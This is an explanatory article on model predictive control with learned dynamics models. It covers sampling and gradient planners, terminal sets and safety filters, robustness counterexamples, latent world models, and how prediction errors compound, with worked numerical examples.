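# Model predictive control with learned dynamics: safe trajectories and model uncertainty

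## How model predictive control chooses actions

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a system, such as a vehicle or a chemical reactor, by predicting the results of different courses of action. It uses a dynamics model, a function that predicts the system's next state from its current state and an action. A computer uses this model to search for a short sequence of actions with a good predicted result. It carries out only the first action, measures the new state, and searches again.

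Engineers have used model predictive control to run chemical plants and oil refineries since the 1980s, mostly with linear models fitted to measurements of the plant. Those processes change slowly, so there is time to solve an optimisation problem between valve adjustments. Faster processors later made the method practical for cars and robots.

Much recent work replaces the engineer's equations with a model learned from data. The control loop stays the same, but it becomes harder to know whether a planned trajectory is safe and how far to trust the prediction behind it.

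### The planning problem

In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, for example, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) drove AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale car, around a dirt track near the limits of its grip. Seven numbers describe the car's state: two for position, then heading, roll, forward speed, sideways speed and the rate at which the heading changes. An action is two numbers, steering and throttle.

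Write x(k) for the state k steps from now and u(k) for the action at that step. The sensors supply the present state, x(0). The dynamics model f supplies the rest:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

The learned dynamics model takes the state x(0) and the action u(0) and predicts the next state, x(1). It then takes x(1) and u(1) and predicts x(2), and so on for H steps. This sequence is called a rollout, and H is called the horizon. Because every state after x(0) is a prediction, an error early in the rollout carries into the input of every later step.

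The planner then has to find the actions u(0), …, u(H−1) that minimise the total cost

J = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(H−1), u(H−1)) + φ(x(H))

while respecting constraints at every step. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the constraints as g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0, where g might be the distance by which the car has left the track.

The function ℓ is the stage cost, which puts a price on each step: so much for driving below the target speed, so much for violent steering. The terminal cost φ puts a price on the last predicted state, and it stands in for everything that happens after the horizon. Without it, a plan that ends at full speed a metre before a hairpin can look excellent, because the crash falls just outside the sum. (A terminal cost alone does not guarantee safety beyond the horizon; that takes further conditions on where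 the plan ends.)

The planner minimises the expected value of J if the system is partly random. Williams and colleagues did this for AutoRally, assuming that the actual positions of the steering and throttle servos differ from the commanded positions by a Gaussian error.

In practice, costs and constraints are less distinct than the formula suggests. Williams and colleagues enforced the steering and throttle limits by clamping every sampled action to its allowed range inside the model, but they treated a collision with the barrier as a large, sudden cost. They did this because a car that cannot avoid the barrier still needs a controller to get it away again, and a planner with a strict constraint would have no admissible plan at that point. The drawback is that savings elsewhere in the sum can in principle outweigh a collision.

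The horizon length is also a compromise. With a short horizon, the planner cannot account for consequences that take time to appear. A longer one makes each rollout slower to compute and lets prediction errors build up over more steps. AutoRally's plans covered two to three seconds.

### One cycle of the loop

Each cycle runs as follows.

1. Estimate the present state from the sensors.
2. Propose action sequences and predict, with the model, the trajectory that each would produce.
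3. Search for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Send the first action of that sequence to the actuators.
5. Measure the new state, move the horizon one step forward and start again.

The unused part of the old plan is usually still decent, so most implementations shift it forward by one step and start the next search from there, which is called warm-starting. AutoRally repeated this cycle 40 times a second, which left 25 milliseconds for each search.

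Model predictive control replans after each step because the model's prediction was at least slightly wrong, and the new measurement shows by how much. Suppose a cart has to travel 10 metres in ten steps, and the model predicts that it moves exactly as far as commanded, but it actually moves only 90% as far. A controller that computes the plan once and follows it without measuring (open-loop control) commands 1 metre ten times, and the cart stops 1 metre short. If the controller instead measures the position after every step and spreads the remaining distance evenly over the remaining steps, its commands grow a little to make up for each shortfall. The cart then ends about 13 centimetres short, even though the controller still uses the same wrong model.

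The usual reason for replanning is that it stops errors from accumulating across the whole task. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which the controller plans H steps and executes the first K before it replans. The paper's experiments used H = 5 and K = 1.

The correction is limited because, in each cycle, the planner still chooses the first action by comparing whole rollouts, including their errors. If the model predicts that the car will grip the road through a bend at a speed where it will actually slide, a new measurement halfway through the slide may come too late to help. A model that ranks two actions wrongly in some state will also repeat that error every time the system returns to that state.

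The main alternative to MPC is a trained policy, a function π that maps a state directly to an action, u = π(x). Reinforcement learning usually produces controllers of this type. Most of the computation happens during training, and choosing an action afterwards takes a single evaluation of π. MPC needs no training beyond that of the model, but it has to search at every step. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, compared the two options for a neural-network model and chose MPC because it was simpler to implement, needed no gradients, and did not require them to fix the length of the task in advance. They also note that a dynamics model does not depend on the goal. If the goal changes, MPC needs a new cost function, whereas a policy generally has to be retrained.

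An MPC controller is itself a policy of sorts, since it returns one action for each state, but it computes that action on demand. Engineers can also train a network to imitate an MPC controller and then run the network without the search, which introduces some approximation error. Schoellig and colleagues cover this approach under the name approximate MPC.

### Three ways to search

A 2.5-second plan for AutoRally at 40 steps a second has 100 steps. Each step has two numbers, so the planner has to choose 200. Trying only ten values for each would mean testing 10²⁰⁰ sequences. When the model and constraints are linear and the cost is a convex quadratic, standard solvers reliably find the best plan. Learned models are rarely linear, and planners that use them mostly rely on one of three methods.

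**Gradient-based planning** improves an action sequence in small steps. The planner starts with a random sequence, rolls it out through the model, and computes the cost. It then calculates how the cost would change if each action changed slightly. The chain rule makes this possible as long as the model is differentiable, because the effect of u(0) on the final state is the product of its effect on x(1), the effect of x(1) on x(2), and so on. The planner moves every action a little in the direction that lowers the cost, then repeats the process. Agrawal and colleagues took 100 such steps per plan. They used a latent world model, which encodes camera images as vectors and predicts how the vectors change. Their basic cost was the squared distance between the last predicted vector and the goal image's vector.

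Each gradient step takes little computation because it needs only one rollout and one backward pass through it. But the search uses only the local gradient, so it can converge to a local minimum far from the best plan or stall where the objective is nearly flat.

**The cross-entropy method (CEM)** needs no slopes at all. Reuven Rubinstein published it in 1999 as a general optimisation method. For planning, it works on a probability distribution over action sequences, typically a Gaussian with a mean and a covariance:

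1. Draw a few hundred sequences from the distribution.
2. Roll each one out and compute its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few, the "elites", and discard the rest.
4. Set the mean and covariance of the distribution to those of the elites.
5. Repeat, and after the last round return the mean as the plan.

Each round of CEM concentrates its samples where the previous round found low costs. This makes CEM more efficient than random shooting, which draws all its sequences from one fixed distribution and picks the one with the lowest cost. Chua and colleagues replaced random shooting with CEM and found that their system learned faster.

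CEM still takes a lot of computation. Agrawal and colleagues drew 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and kept 30 elites, so one plan required 9,000 rollouts, compared with 100 for their gradient-based planner. On PushT, a task in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, planning took from a few minutes to over half an hour with CEM and from seconds to a couple of minutes with gradients, depending on the settings.

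CEM used more computation than gradient-based planning but failed less often with the same model. On PushT, CEM failed in 8% of trials and gradient-based planning in 24%. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the failure rates were 34% and 58%. On a third task, steering through a door between two rooms, they were 18% and 20%, a difference of one trial in 50. These results depend on the model as well as the search method. After Agrawal and colleagues retrained the model on deliberately perturbed data, gradient-based planning failed no more often on any of these tasks than CEM had with the original model.

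Others have tried to reduce the computation that CEM itself needs. In *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) drew actions that are correlated from one step to the next and added memory to the search, which reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.7 to 22. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) replaces the random draws with deterministic ones.

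**Model predictive path integral control (MPPI)** is the method that Williams and colleagues developed for AutoRally. It too samples sequences and rolls them out, but it discards none of them outright. It starts from the plan left over from the previous cycle and adds random Gaussian perturbations to make, say, 1,200 variants. If variant i has cost S(i), and the cheapest variant has cost ρ, then variant i gets the weight

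w(i) = exp(−(S(i) − ρ)/λ) / Σ exp(−(S(j) − ρ)/λ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all variants j, so that the weights add up to 1. The new plan is the weighted average of all the variants. Subtracting ρ does not change the weights; it only stops the exponentials from becoming too small for the computer to represent. In AutoRally's controller, a filter then smooths the averaged plan, since random sampling otherwise makes the steering jitter.

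Three variants with first actions of 0, 1 and 2 might have costs of 1, 2 and 4. Subtracting the lowest cost leaves 0, 1 and 3. With λ set to 1, the exponentials exp(−cost/λ) of these differences are 1, 0.368 and 0.050. Dividing each by their total, 1.418, gives weights of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The new first action is therefore 0.705 × 0 + 0.260 × 1 + 0.035 × 2, or about 0.33. The same weights apply to every later action in the plan.

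The temperature λ, which Williams and colleagues call the inverse temperature, sets how sharply the average favours low-cost variants. At λ = 10, the same three variants get nearly equal weights and the new action is about 0.90. At λ = 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest-cost variant and the new action is 0 to three decimal places. CEM with two elites would return 0.5 because it weights every elite equally, regardless of cost. Williams and colleagues point out that their weighting, by contrast, can nearly ignore a sample that barely makes it into the elite.

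If half of the good variants pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run straight into it. The basic MPPI algorithm doesn't detect this, because it sends the averaged action to the car without first simulating the averaged plan.

Both methods needed changes to run in a fast loop. Williams and colleagues left the covariance update out of the CEM controller they built for comparison. With the update, the covariance shrinks quickly once the search finds a good trajectory. On a moving car, that trajectory can become catastrophic within a few time steps, and by then the samples are too close together to include a safe alternative. For a similar reason, their MPPI controller drew just under 1% of its samples around zero action instead of around the previous plan, so that it could recover if a hard bump made that plan useless.

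Rolling out 1,200 variants of 100 steps, 40 times a second, requires 4.8 million model evaluations per second, which a graphics processor on board the car ran in parallel. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) reports that MPPI could drive the car up to and beyond the track's friction limits.

### Where the model comes from

The loop works the same way however f was obtained. CEM and MPPI only need to evaluate f. Gradient-based planning also needs its derivatives, which are easy to compute when f is a neural network.

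The dynamics model can come from physics or from data. To build one from physics, an engineer writes down equations of motion and measures the masses, lengths and friction coefficients in them. To build one from data, the engineer records states and actions from the real system, then fits a flexible function that reproduces the recorded transitions. Many models combine the two. Schoellig and colleagues write the general case as the sum of a nominal model, which holds the prior knowledge, and a learned part, which accounts for what the nominal model misses. With no prior knowledge, the nominal model is zero.

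AutoRally shows why an engineer might want learned dynamics. Standard friction models describe tyres on pavement, but this car slid on dirt, and its body rolled enough in the bends to make simplified vehicle equations inaccurate. Williams and colleagues therefore built two models from the same 30 minutes of human driving. The first kept the terms of a textbook vehicle model, added four more chosen by trial and error, and used the data only to set the coefficients. The second was a neural network with no vehicle equations for the forces. The network predicted better, with a mean squared error of 1.39, compared with 2.07 for the first model.

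A model with a better average score on recorded driving is not necessarily better for planning, because the search can generate manoeuvres that are not in the recordings. According to Schoellig and colleagues, data constrain a model in the regions the samples cover, and the structure built into the model shapes its predictions elsewhere.

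## What makes a planned trajectory safe

A plan can be unsafe even when all its predictions are correct. The requirements for safety beyond accurate prediction are easiest to see if we assume the model is exact.

### Why checking the horizon is not enough

Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall and approaching it at 10 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s². The planner has a 1-second horizon and replans every half second. Its objective favours speed, and its only constraint is that the car must stay short of the wall.

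Coasting passes this check. After 1 second the car will be 2 metres from the wall, still moving at 10 m/s, without having touched anything. So the car coasts for half a second, and when the planner searches again, 7 metres remain. Stopping from speed v at 5 m/s² takes v²/10 metres, which is 10 metres at this speed. Even under full braking, the car would travel 7.5 metres over the next second, so no admissible plan exists, and the car will hit the wall at 5.5 m/s or more. The model predicted every position correctly, and half a second earlier the car could still have stopped, because it had 12 metres and needed only 10.

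Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states satisfy all the constraints, but every sequence of actions from them leads to a later violation. The planner must also avoid these states.

One remedy is to require that, in the last predicted state, the car's stopping distance, v²/10, is no greater than d, the distance left to the wall. Coasting for the full second now fails because it ends 2 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 10 metres. Coasting for half a second and then braking fully also fails, because it ends 2.6 metres from the wall at 7.5 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 5.6 metres. The gentlest initial braking that passes is about 2.85 m/s² for the first half second, followed by full braking for the remaining half second. The condition therefore forces the car to start braking immediately, even though it could not reach the wall within the horizon.

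A longer horizon would also have worked here. With a horizon of 2.5 seconds, every plan would leave enough time after its first action to stop completely from 10 m/s, so any first action that made a collision unavoidable would lead to a collision within the plan. But the designer would then have to know in advance how long the horizon needs to be.

### Invariant sets and recursive feasibility

The states with v²/10 ≤ d form an invariant set, a set of states that the system can be kept inside forever without breaking a constraint. In the car's case, braking fully does this: the speed and the remaining distance shrink together, and once the car has stopped it stays put. (Control theorists often call such a set control invariant, and reserve "forward invariant" for a set that the system stays inside under one fixed policy.)

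The plan must end in a set of states called the terminal set. The engineer also needs a terminal controller, a rule κ that gives an action κ(x) for every state x in the set. Each action must satisfy the constraints and keep the next state in the set. For the car, κ is full braking.

The terminal set does not have to contain every safe state. The engineer could include only the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall, which are simpler to describe. But a car travelling at 10 m/s cannot stop within the 1-second horizon, so the planner would find no admissible plan at the start, even though the car is safe. Reaching a smaller terminal set generally requires a longer horizon.

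A terminal set with these properties gives the planner recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. One proves this by constructing the next solution from the current one.

1. Suppose the current plan u(0), …, u(H−1) satisfies all constraints and leads through the states x(1), …, x(H), with x(H) in the terminal set.
2. The controller carries out u(0). Because the model is exact, the system arrives at x(1), as predicted.
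3. Drop u(0) from the plan and append the terminal controller's action. The result is u(1), …, u(H−1), κ(x(H)).
4. All but the last of these actions lead through states that the old plan already covered. The last one starts in the terminal set, so it breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal set again.

The new sequence is therefore an admissible plan from x(1), and the same argument applies at every later step. In the car example, the first plan is to brake at 2.85 m/s² and then at 5 m/s². Half a second later, the construction yields two half-second steps of full braking, which satisfies the terminal condition exactly.

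A planned trajectory does not have to be optimal to be safe. *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, 2011) uses the shifted plan as a warm start and accepts any admissible plan whose objective value is no higher than the shifted plan's. This matters for sampling methods such as CEM and MPPI, which may draw no admissible sequence when the constraints leave little room. The controller can then fall back on the shifted plan. To know when to do so, it has to check that the plan it is about to execute is admissible, but basic MPPI does not check its averaged plan.

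Recursive feasibility keeps the system within its constraints but does not ensure that it gets anywhere. For that, the standard proofs add a condition on the terminal cost φ:

φ(f(x, κ(x))) + ℓ(x, κ(x)) ≤ φ(x)

Under the terminal controller, the terminal cost must fall at each step by at least that step's stage cost. The shifted plan's total cost is then at least ℓ(x(0), u(0)) lower than the old plan's, because the first step is gone and the fall in terminal cost at least offsets the stage cost of the appended step. If the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target, the plan's cost keeps falling and the system converges to the target. Pannocchia and colleagues show that the system still converges when the plan is suboptimal, given one further technical condition near the target.

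Step 2 is the weak point of the proof. The car's gentlest admissible plan leaves no margin. If the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, then after the first half second the car needs 7.51 metres to stop and has only 7.36. Guarantees that hold despite such errors need stricter constraints inside the planner, which a later section covers.

### Hard limits, soft limits and budgets

So far the wall has been a hard constraint, g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 at every step. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, treat this as the strongest of three levels of safety. The second is a chance constraint, which must hold with at least a stated probability. At the lowest level, the controller only encourages constraint satisfaction. Real controllers often mix the levels, putting hard limits on the actions, which the hardware enforces anyway, and softer limits on the state.

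A soft constraint lets the planner exceed the limit at a price. The planner chooses an extra variable ε(k) ≥ 0 for each step, called the slack, and the constraint becomes

g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ ε(k)

The cost then gains a penalty on the slack, typically a linear term λ₁ Σ ε(k) plus a quadratic term λ₂ Σ ε(k)².

Linear and quadratic penalties behave differently. If a robot on a track should not go past 1 metre but would ideally stop at 2 metres, the planner can minimize (x − 2)², where x is the stopping position in metres. With a hard constraint, the robot stops at 1 metre. With a linear penalty of weight 1 on the overshoot, it stops at 1.5 metres. Once the weight reaches 2, it stops at exactly 1 metre, as with the hard constraint, and the penalty is called exact. With a quadratic penalty alone, the robot always overshoots a little, because the penalty for a very small violation is close to zero.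 At a weight of 100, the overshoot is about 1 centimetre.

Schoellig and colleagues state that, for convex problems, the soft problem has the same solution as the hard one if λ₁ is large enough and the hard problem has a solution. λ₁ is large enough when it is at least the rate at which the cost would fall if the constraint were relaxed. That rate changes with the state, so a weight that is large enough in one state may be too small in another. Problems with nonlinear learned models are rarely convex, so the rule is not guaranteed to hold for them.

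Softening a constraint helps most when no admissible plan exists, which is why AutoRally's planner treated the barrier as a cost. At 7 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, a heavily weighted soft constraint still produces full braking, which reduces the impact speed. But a planner with this constraint would still have coasted during the first half second, because that plan involved no violation to penalise, so slack does not replace the terminal condition.

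Pannocchia and colleagues argue that any controller with state constraints needs a way to handle infeasible problems while it runs, because nobody can guarantee that real disturbances will stay within the range the designer assumed. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) softens its state constraints with exact penalties for much the same reason.

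Reinforcement learning often uses a third kind of limit, on the expected total violation:

E[Σ c(x(k), u(k))] ≤ D

Here c measures the violation at each step and D is a budget for the whole run. The constraint limits the average total violation across runs, but not the total in any single run. If c counts collisions, a controller that collides five times in one run out of ten and a controller that collides once in every second run both have an expected total of 0.5, so both meet a budget of 0.5. Brunke and colleagues write the sum with the constraint function itself, which is negative whenever the system is within its limits, so a comfortable margin on some steps can offset a violation on others. If c is never negative and the budget is zero, the condition is as strict as a hard constraint, except for events of probability zero.

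### Safety filters

The terminal-set argument does not depend on the cost function, so we can also use it to protect a system when another controller, such as a reinforcement-learning policy or a human driver, proposes the actions. A safety filter between that controller and the actuators passes a proposed action if a safe continuation exists and otherwise changes it.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, built such a filter out of MPC. At every step, the predictive safety filter receives a proposed action u_L and solves this problem:

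minimise ‖u(0) − u_L‖ over u(0), …, u(H−1), subject to

- x(0) = the measured state
- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) for i = 0, …, H−1
- g(x(i), u(i)) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, H−1
- x(H) lies in the terminal set

The filter then sends u(0) to the actuators. If a safe continuation exists after u_L, the smallest possible difference is zero and the proposal passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the nearest action that has a safe continuation. For example, if a policy proposes coasting 12 metres from the wall, a filter with the 1-second horizon and the same terminal set brakes at 2.85 m/s² instead. A proposal to brake at 3 m/s² would pass unchanged. The remaining actions u(1), …, u(H−1) are a backup plan, and the objective does not include that plan's speed or comfort.

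In the version for an exact model, Wabersich and Zeilinger also keep the plan inside the region where the model is known to be right. Their condition on the terminal set is slightly weaker than the one in the proof above. Once the system enters the set, a known controller must be able to respect the constraints forever, but the state may leave the set. The previous plan, extended by one action, can therefore end outside the terminal set, so a problem that was solvable at one step may have no solution at the next. In that case the filter solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. This shorter problem always has a solution, because the rest of the last backup plan satisfies its constraints. If this keeps happening until the plan runs out, the system has reached the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

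**Reachability analysis**, an older approach, starts from the states that violate a constraint and works backwards to find every state from which the system cannot avoid them. The remaining states form the largest safe set. For the car, this is the set v²/10 ≤ d, which took one line of algebra to find. In general, a computer has to tabulate a function over a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each of the seven variables in AutoRally's state, the table would have 10¹⁴ entries.

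A **control barrier function** is a function b(x) that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action such that

b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

where α is a continuous, increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. This condition limits how fast the system may use up its margin. For the car, take b = d − v²/10, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, which is 2 metres at the start. If α(r) = r, the car may use the whole margin in one step, and the filter again turns coasting into braking at 2.85 m/s². If α(r) = r/2, at least 1 metre has to remain after the first step, and the car has to brake at about 3.9 m/s².

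Schoellig and colleagues compare the three methods by where the computation happens:

| Method | Before operation | At each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Compute the largest safe set, usually on a grid | Evaluate the stored function | The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Control barrier function | Find a valid function b | Solve a one-step problem | A valid b is hard to construct for nonlinear systems, and its safe set is generally smaller than the largest one |
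| Predictive safety filter | Choose a small terminal set and its controller | Plan a whole backup trajectory | The planning problem is nonconvex for nonlinear dynamics |

The predictive filter establishes that a state is safe by finding a trajectory from it to the terminal set, so it doesn't need an explicit description of the full safe set. If the terminal set contains only standstill in front of the wall, a 2-second horizon is long enough to identify every state from which the car can stop, at speeds up to 10 m/s. However, the filter has to solve a harder problem at each step, and a solver for nonconvex problems can miss a safe trajectory that exists. The filter then intervenes unnecessarily, which reduces performance but doesn't compromise safety as long as the filter still has the previous backup plan.

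Model predictive shielding, a related method, replaces the search with a simulation of one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, from the state that the proposed action would lead to. The controller takes the action if the simulated trajectory stays within the constraints, and otherwise switches to the backup policy. This needs far less computation, but it rejects actions that only a better backup manoeuvre could make safe.

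All of these guarantees depend on the model, and a small deviation from it can put the system in a state where the predictive filter's problem has no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore adds a second problem with soft constraints. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back towards the states where the original filter works. Filters for systems that observe the world through a camera may have to learn the constraint as well.

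### Stable with an exact model, unstable with a tiny error

A controller that works with an exact model can fail completely with a nearly exact one. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) showed this in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*. In their examples, MPC with an exact model brings a nonlinear system to its target, but arbitrarily small disturbances destroy that stability.

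Andrew Teel, one of the paper's authors, published an example the same year that takes only a few lines to check. The state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and |x| is its distance from the origin, which is the target. The action u is a number between −1 and 1. The dynamics are

x₁ → x₁(1 − u)

x₂ → |x|·u

The planner has a horizon of two steps, and the plan must end exactly at the origin. From any state off the vertical axis (x₁ ≠ 0), only one plan does this. It applies u = 1, which moves the state to (0, |x|) on the axis, and then u = 0, which moves it to the origin. From a state on the axis, u = 0 reaches the origin in one step. Starting from (1, 1), the controlled system moves to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0), where it stays.

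Now let a disturbance add 0.001 to x₁ after every step. The first step ends at (0.001, 1.41) instead of (0, 1.41). The state is no longer on the axis, so the only admissible plan is again to move to the axis and then jump to the origin. MPC executes only the first action of each plan, and the disturbance then pushes the state off the axis again, so the controller never makes the jump. The state never comes closer to the origin than 1.41 and slowly drifts away. A disturbance of one billionth would have the same effect, with a slower drift.

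The planning problem has a solution at every step of this failure, so recursive feasibility holds, but the argument that the plan's cost must keep falling does not. With a stage cost of |x|² + u², the best plan from (0, 1) has a cost of 1, while the best plan from a point just beside it has a cost of about 3. After every step, the disturbance moves the system across this jump and cancels the progress the step made.

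*Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), an earlier conference paper by the same four researchers, shows this behaviour in problems with state constraints and in problems that combine a terminal constraint with a short horizon. Teel's example belongs to the second group, and extending its horizon from two steps to three fixes the problem. With the stage cost above, the optimal plan from (0.001, 1.41) then starts with u almost exactly 0, which immediately takes the state close to the origin. The disturbed system then stays within a few thousandths of its target.

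The result does not apply to all MPC. Allan and colleagues note that linear MPC with a quadratic cost and flat-sided (polyhedral) constraint sets is robust. They also prove that nonlinear MPC is robust if the model and costs are continuous, the state constraints are soft, and the terminal set consists of all states whose terminal cost is below some threshold. The terminal controller moves states on the edge of such a set into its interior, so a plan that just reaches the set still reaches it after a small disturbance. In Teel's example, the terminal set is a single point and has no interior. Griffith and Biegler report in the conference abstract *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that replacing hard inequality constraints with penalised soft ones made all three examples from the 2004 paper robust.

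A controller can be robust even when its optimal cost jumps. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, studied a system in which the control u moves one coordinate and u³ moves the other, again with a terminal set that contains only the origin. The optimal cost jumps along a whole curve through the state space. But a single control move takes the system into a region that does not touch the curve, and the gap between the region and the curve widens with distance from the origin. A small disturbance can therefore push the state across the curve only near the origin, where the jump is small, so the controller is robust.

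The positive theorem guarantees that the controller tolerates disturbances up to some nonzero size, but it doesn't give that size. An engineer whose learned model may have large errors needs to know it, or needs a controller designed around a stated error bound.

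## Planning with a learned model of the dynamics

The size and location of a model's errors depend partly on how much of the model is learned from data. In some models, only a few coefficients in known equations are fitted to data. In others, a neural network learns the dynamics and even the variables that describe the state. Learning more of the model from data leaves fewer of the designer's wrong assumptions in it, but also less known structure to constrain its predictions where data are missing.

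### From fitted coefficients to neural networks

If an engineer knows that a braking car loses speed at a constant rate a, the dynamics model is v(k+1) = v(k) − a·Δt, where Δt is the length of a step. Only a has to come from data. Engineers usually fit such models by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded next states. When the coefficients enter the equations linearly, as a does here, a formula gives their best values without iterative training. A few minutes of data can be enough because there are so few coefficients to fit. Schoellig and colleagues add that engineers can bound the error in the fitted coefficients and give that bound to a robust controller. However much data is used, this model can't represent brakes fading as they heat up, because the equation has no term for it.

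The equations can also be a convenient simplification rather than a law of physics. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, used a linear model to control the fans and water valves that cool a Google data centre. They fitted the model to a few hours of data, collected while the system varied its controls within a safe range. Their controller regulated temperature and airflow on the server floor more efficiently than the existing controllers. A linear model can work in such a setting because the controller only has to keep the system near one operating point.

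Engineers can also keep a full physical model and learn only its errors. If the physical model predicts that a cart will move 1 metre and the cart moves 0.9 metres, the training target for that state and action is a correction of −0.1 metres. The learned part is often a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. The engineer chooses a kernel, a function that sets how similar the corrections for two inputs should be. The predictions then follow from a formula, as in least squares. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero predicts no correction, so the combined model makes the same prediction as the physical model.

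A predictive controller can use simple equations for most of a vehicle's motion and use data to account for forces that are hard to write down. Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues (2019) did this with a full-size driverless racing car in *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing*. Their controller used a Gaussian process, which becomes slow as data accumulate, so it kept only 300 data points, choosing them for the information they added and updating them while driving. Lap times fell by 10%. In *Data-Driven MPC for Quadrotors*, Torrente, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) learned the aerodynamic forces on a quadrotor that flew at up to 14 m/s, and reduced its tracking error at high speed by up to 70%.

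A neural network trained from scratch has no equations of motion to correct, but the engineer still chooses the state variables and the network's size. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) also used the fact that a state changes little between steps, training the network to predict the change instead of the next state. They divided each squared error by the variance of that quantity in the data because the velocities, usually about ten times larger than the positions, would otherwise have dominated the loss.

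Such a network needs recordings that cover the situations a planner will consider. Lutter and colleagues recorded 500 episodes for each of five simulated systems, or about one to five hours of data per system. The recordings came from a policy at several stages of its training, so they included random and skilled movements. A CEM planner with the learned models controlled four of the systems nearly as well as it did with the true simulator. Every learned model failed on the fifth system, a humanoid that had to stand.

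### Latent world models

All the models described so far need a state that sensors can measure, such as a position or a speed. But a robot that has to move a cup may have only a camera. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 numbers, and few of them matter for the task.

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a world model as a predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. A latent world model makes these predictions in a learned vector space. It has two parts. The encoder E turns an observation o(k) into a vector z(k) = E(o(k)), and the predictor P estimates the next vector from the present one and an action:

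ẑ(k+1) = P(z(k), u(k))

A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so the predictor usually receives several past frames as well.

To specify a task, the user supplies an image of the desired result, o_g. The planner encodes it and searches for the actions whose last predicted vector lies closest to the encoded goal:

J = ‖ẑ(H) − E(o_g)‖

This cost has a terminal term but no stage terms. The planner never has to generate an image. The training data are recordings of images and actions, without rewards or task labels. The model keeps almost no knowledge of mechanics, apart from what the encoder learned from other images or video.

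The natural training loss is the distance between the predicted vector and the encoding of the next image. But if the encoder and predictor train together on this loss alone, the encoder can map every image to the same vector. This failure, called collapse, makes the model useless even though its predictions are always right.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids collapse by encoding images with DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. DINOv2's weights stay fixed, and only the predictor learns from the robot's data. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead trains both the encoder and the predictor from raw pixels. To prevent collapse, it adds a second term to the loss that pushes the encodings towards a Gaussian distribution, which a constant encoding cannot match.

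*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, which also has a frozen encoder, but one trained on video. The encoder turns each image into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell. A predictor with about 300 million parameters runs on top of the encoder and was trained on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm under human remote control, including failed attempts. An action is the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between two frames a quarter of a second apart. The planner uses CEM with the cost above and replans after every action.

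The distance-to-goal cost is easy to specify, but it ignores everything before the last step. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) object in *ACID* that it doesn't establish whether the predicted motion can be carried out. Even when the prediction is right, the cost can be misleading, because many tasks require the robot to move away from the goal image first.

### How errors compound

Even if a learned model's one-step prediction error never exceeds ε, its error over a rollout of H steps can be much larger than Hε.

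Let e(k) be the distance between the true and the predicted state after k steps. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states under the same action. At the next step, the dynamics stretch the existing error to at most L·e(k), and the model adds a new error of at most ε:

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

The rollout starts from the measured state, so e(0) = 0. The error is then at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series for H steps gives

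e(H) ≤ ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

for any L other than 1. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 1.64 after 30. Tripling the horizon has multiplied it by ten. To bring the 30-step bound back down to 0.16, an engineer would have to reduce the one-step error from 0.01 to about 0.001.

The factor L is a property of the system, so training the model doesn't change it. If L = 1, the one-step errors add up, and the bound reaches 0.1 after 10 steps and 0.3 after 30. If L = 0.9, earlier errors shrink at each step, and the bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. A cart that rolls to a halt is therefore easier to predict over many steps than a pole balanced on its end, even when the one-step error is the same.

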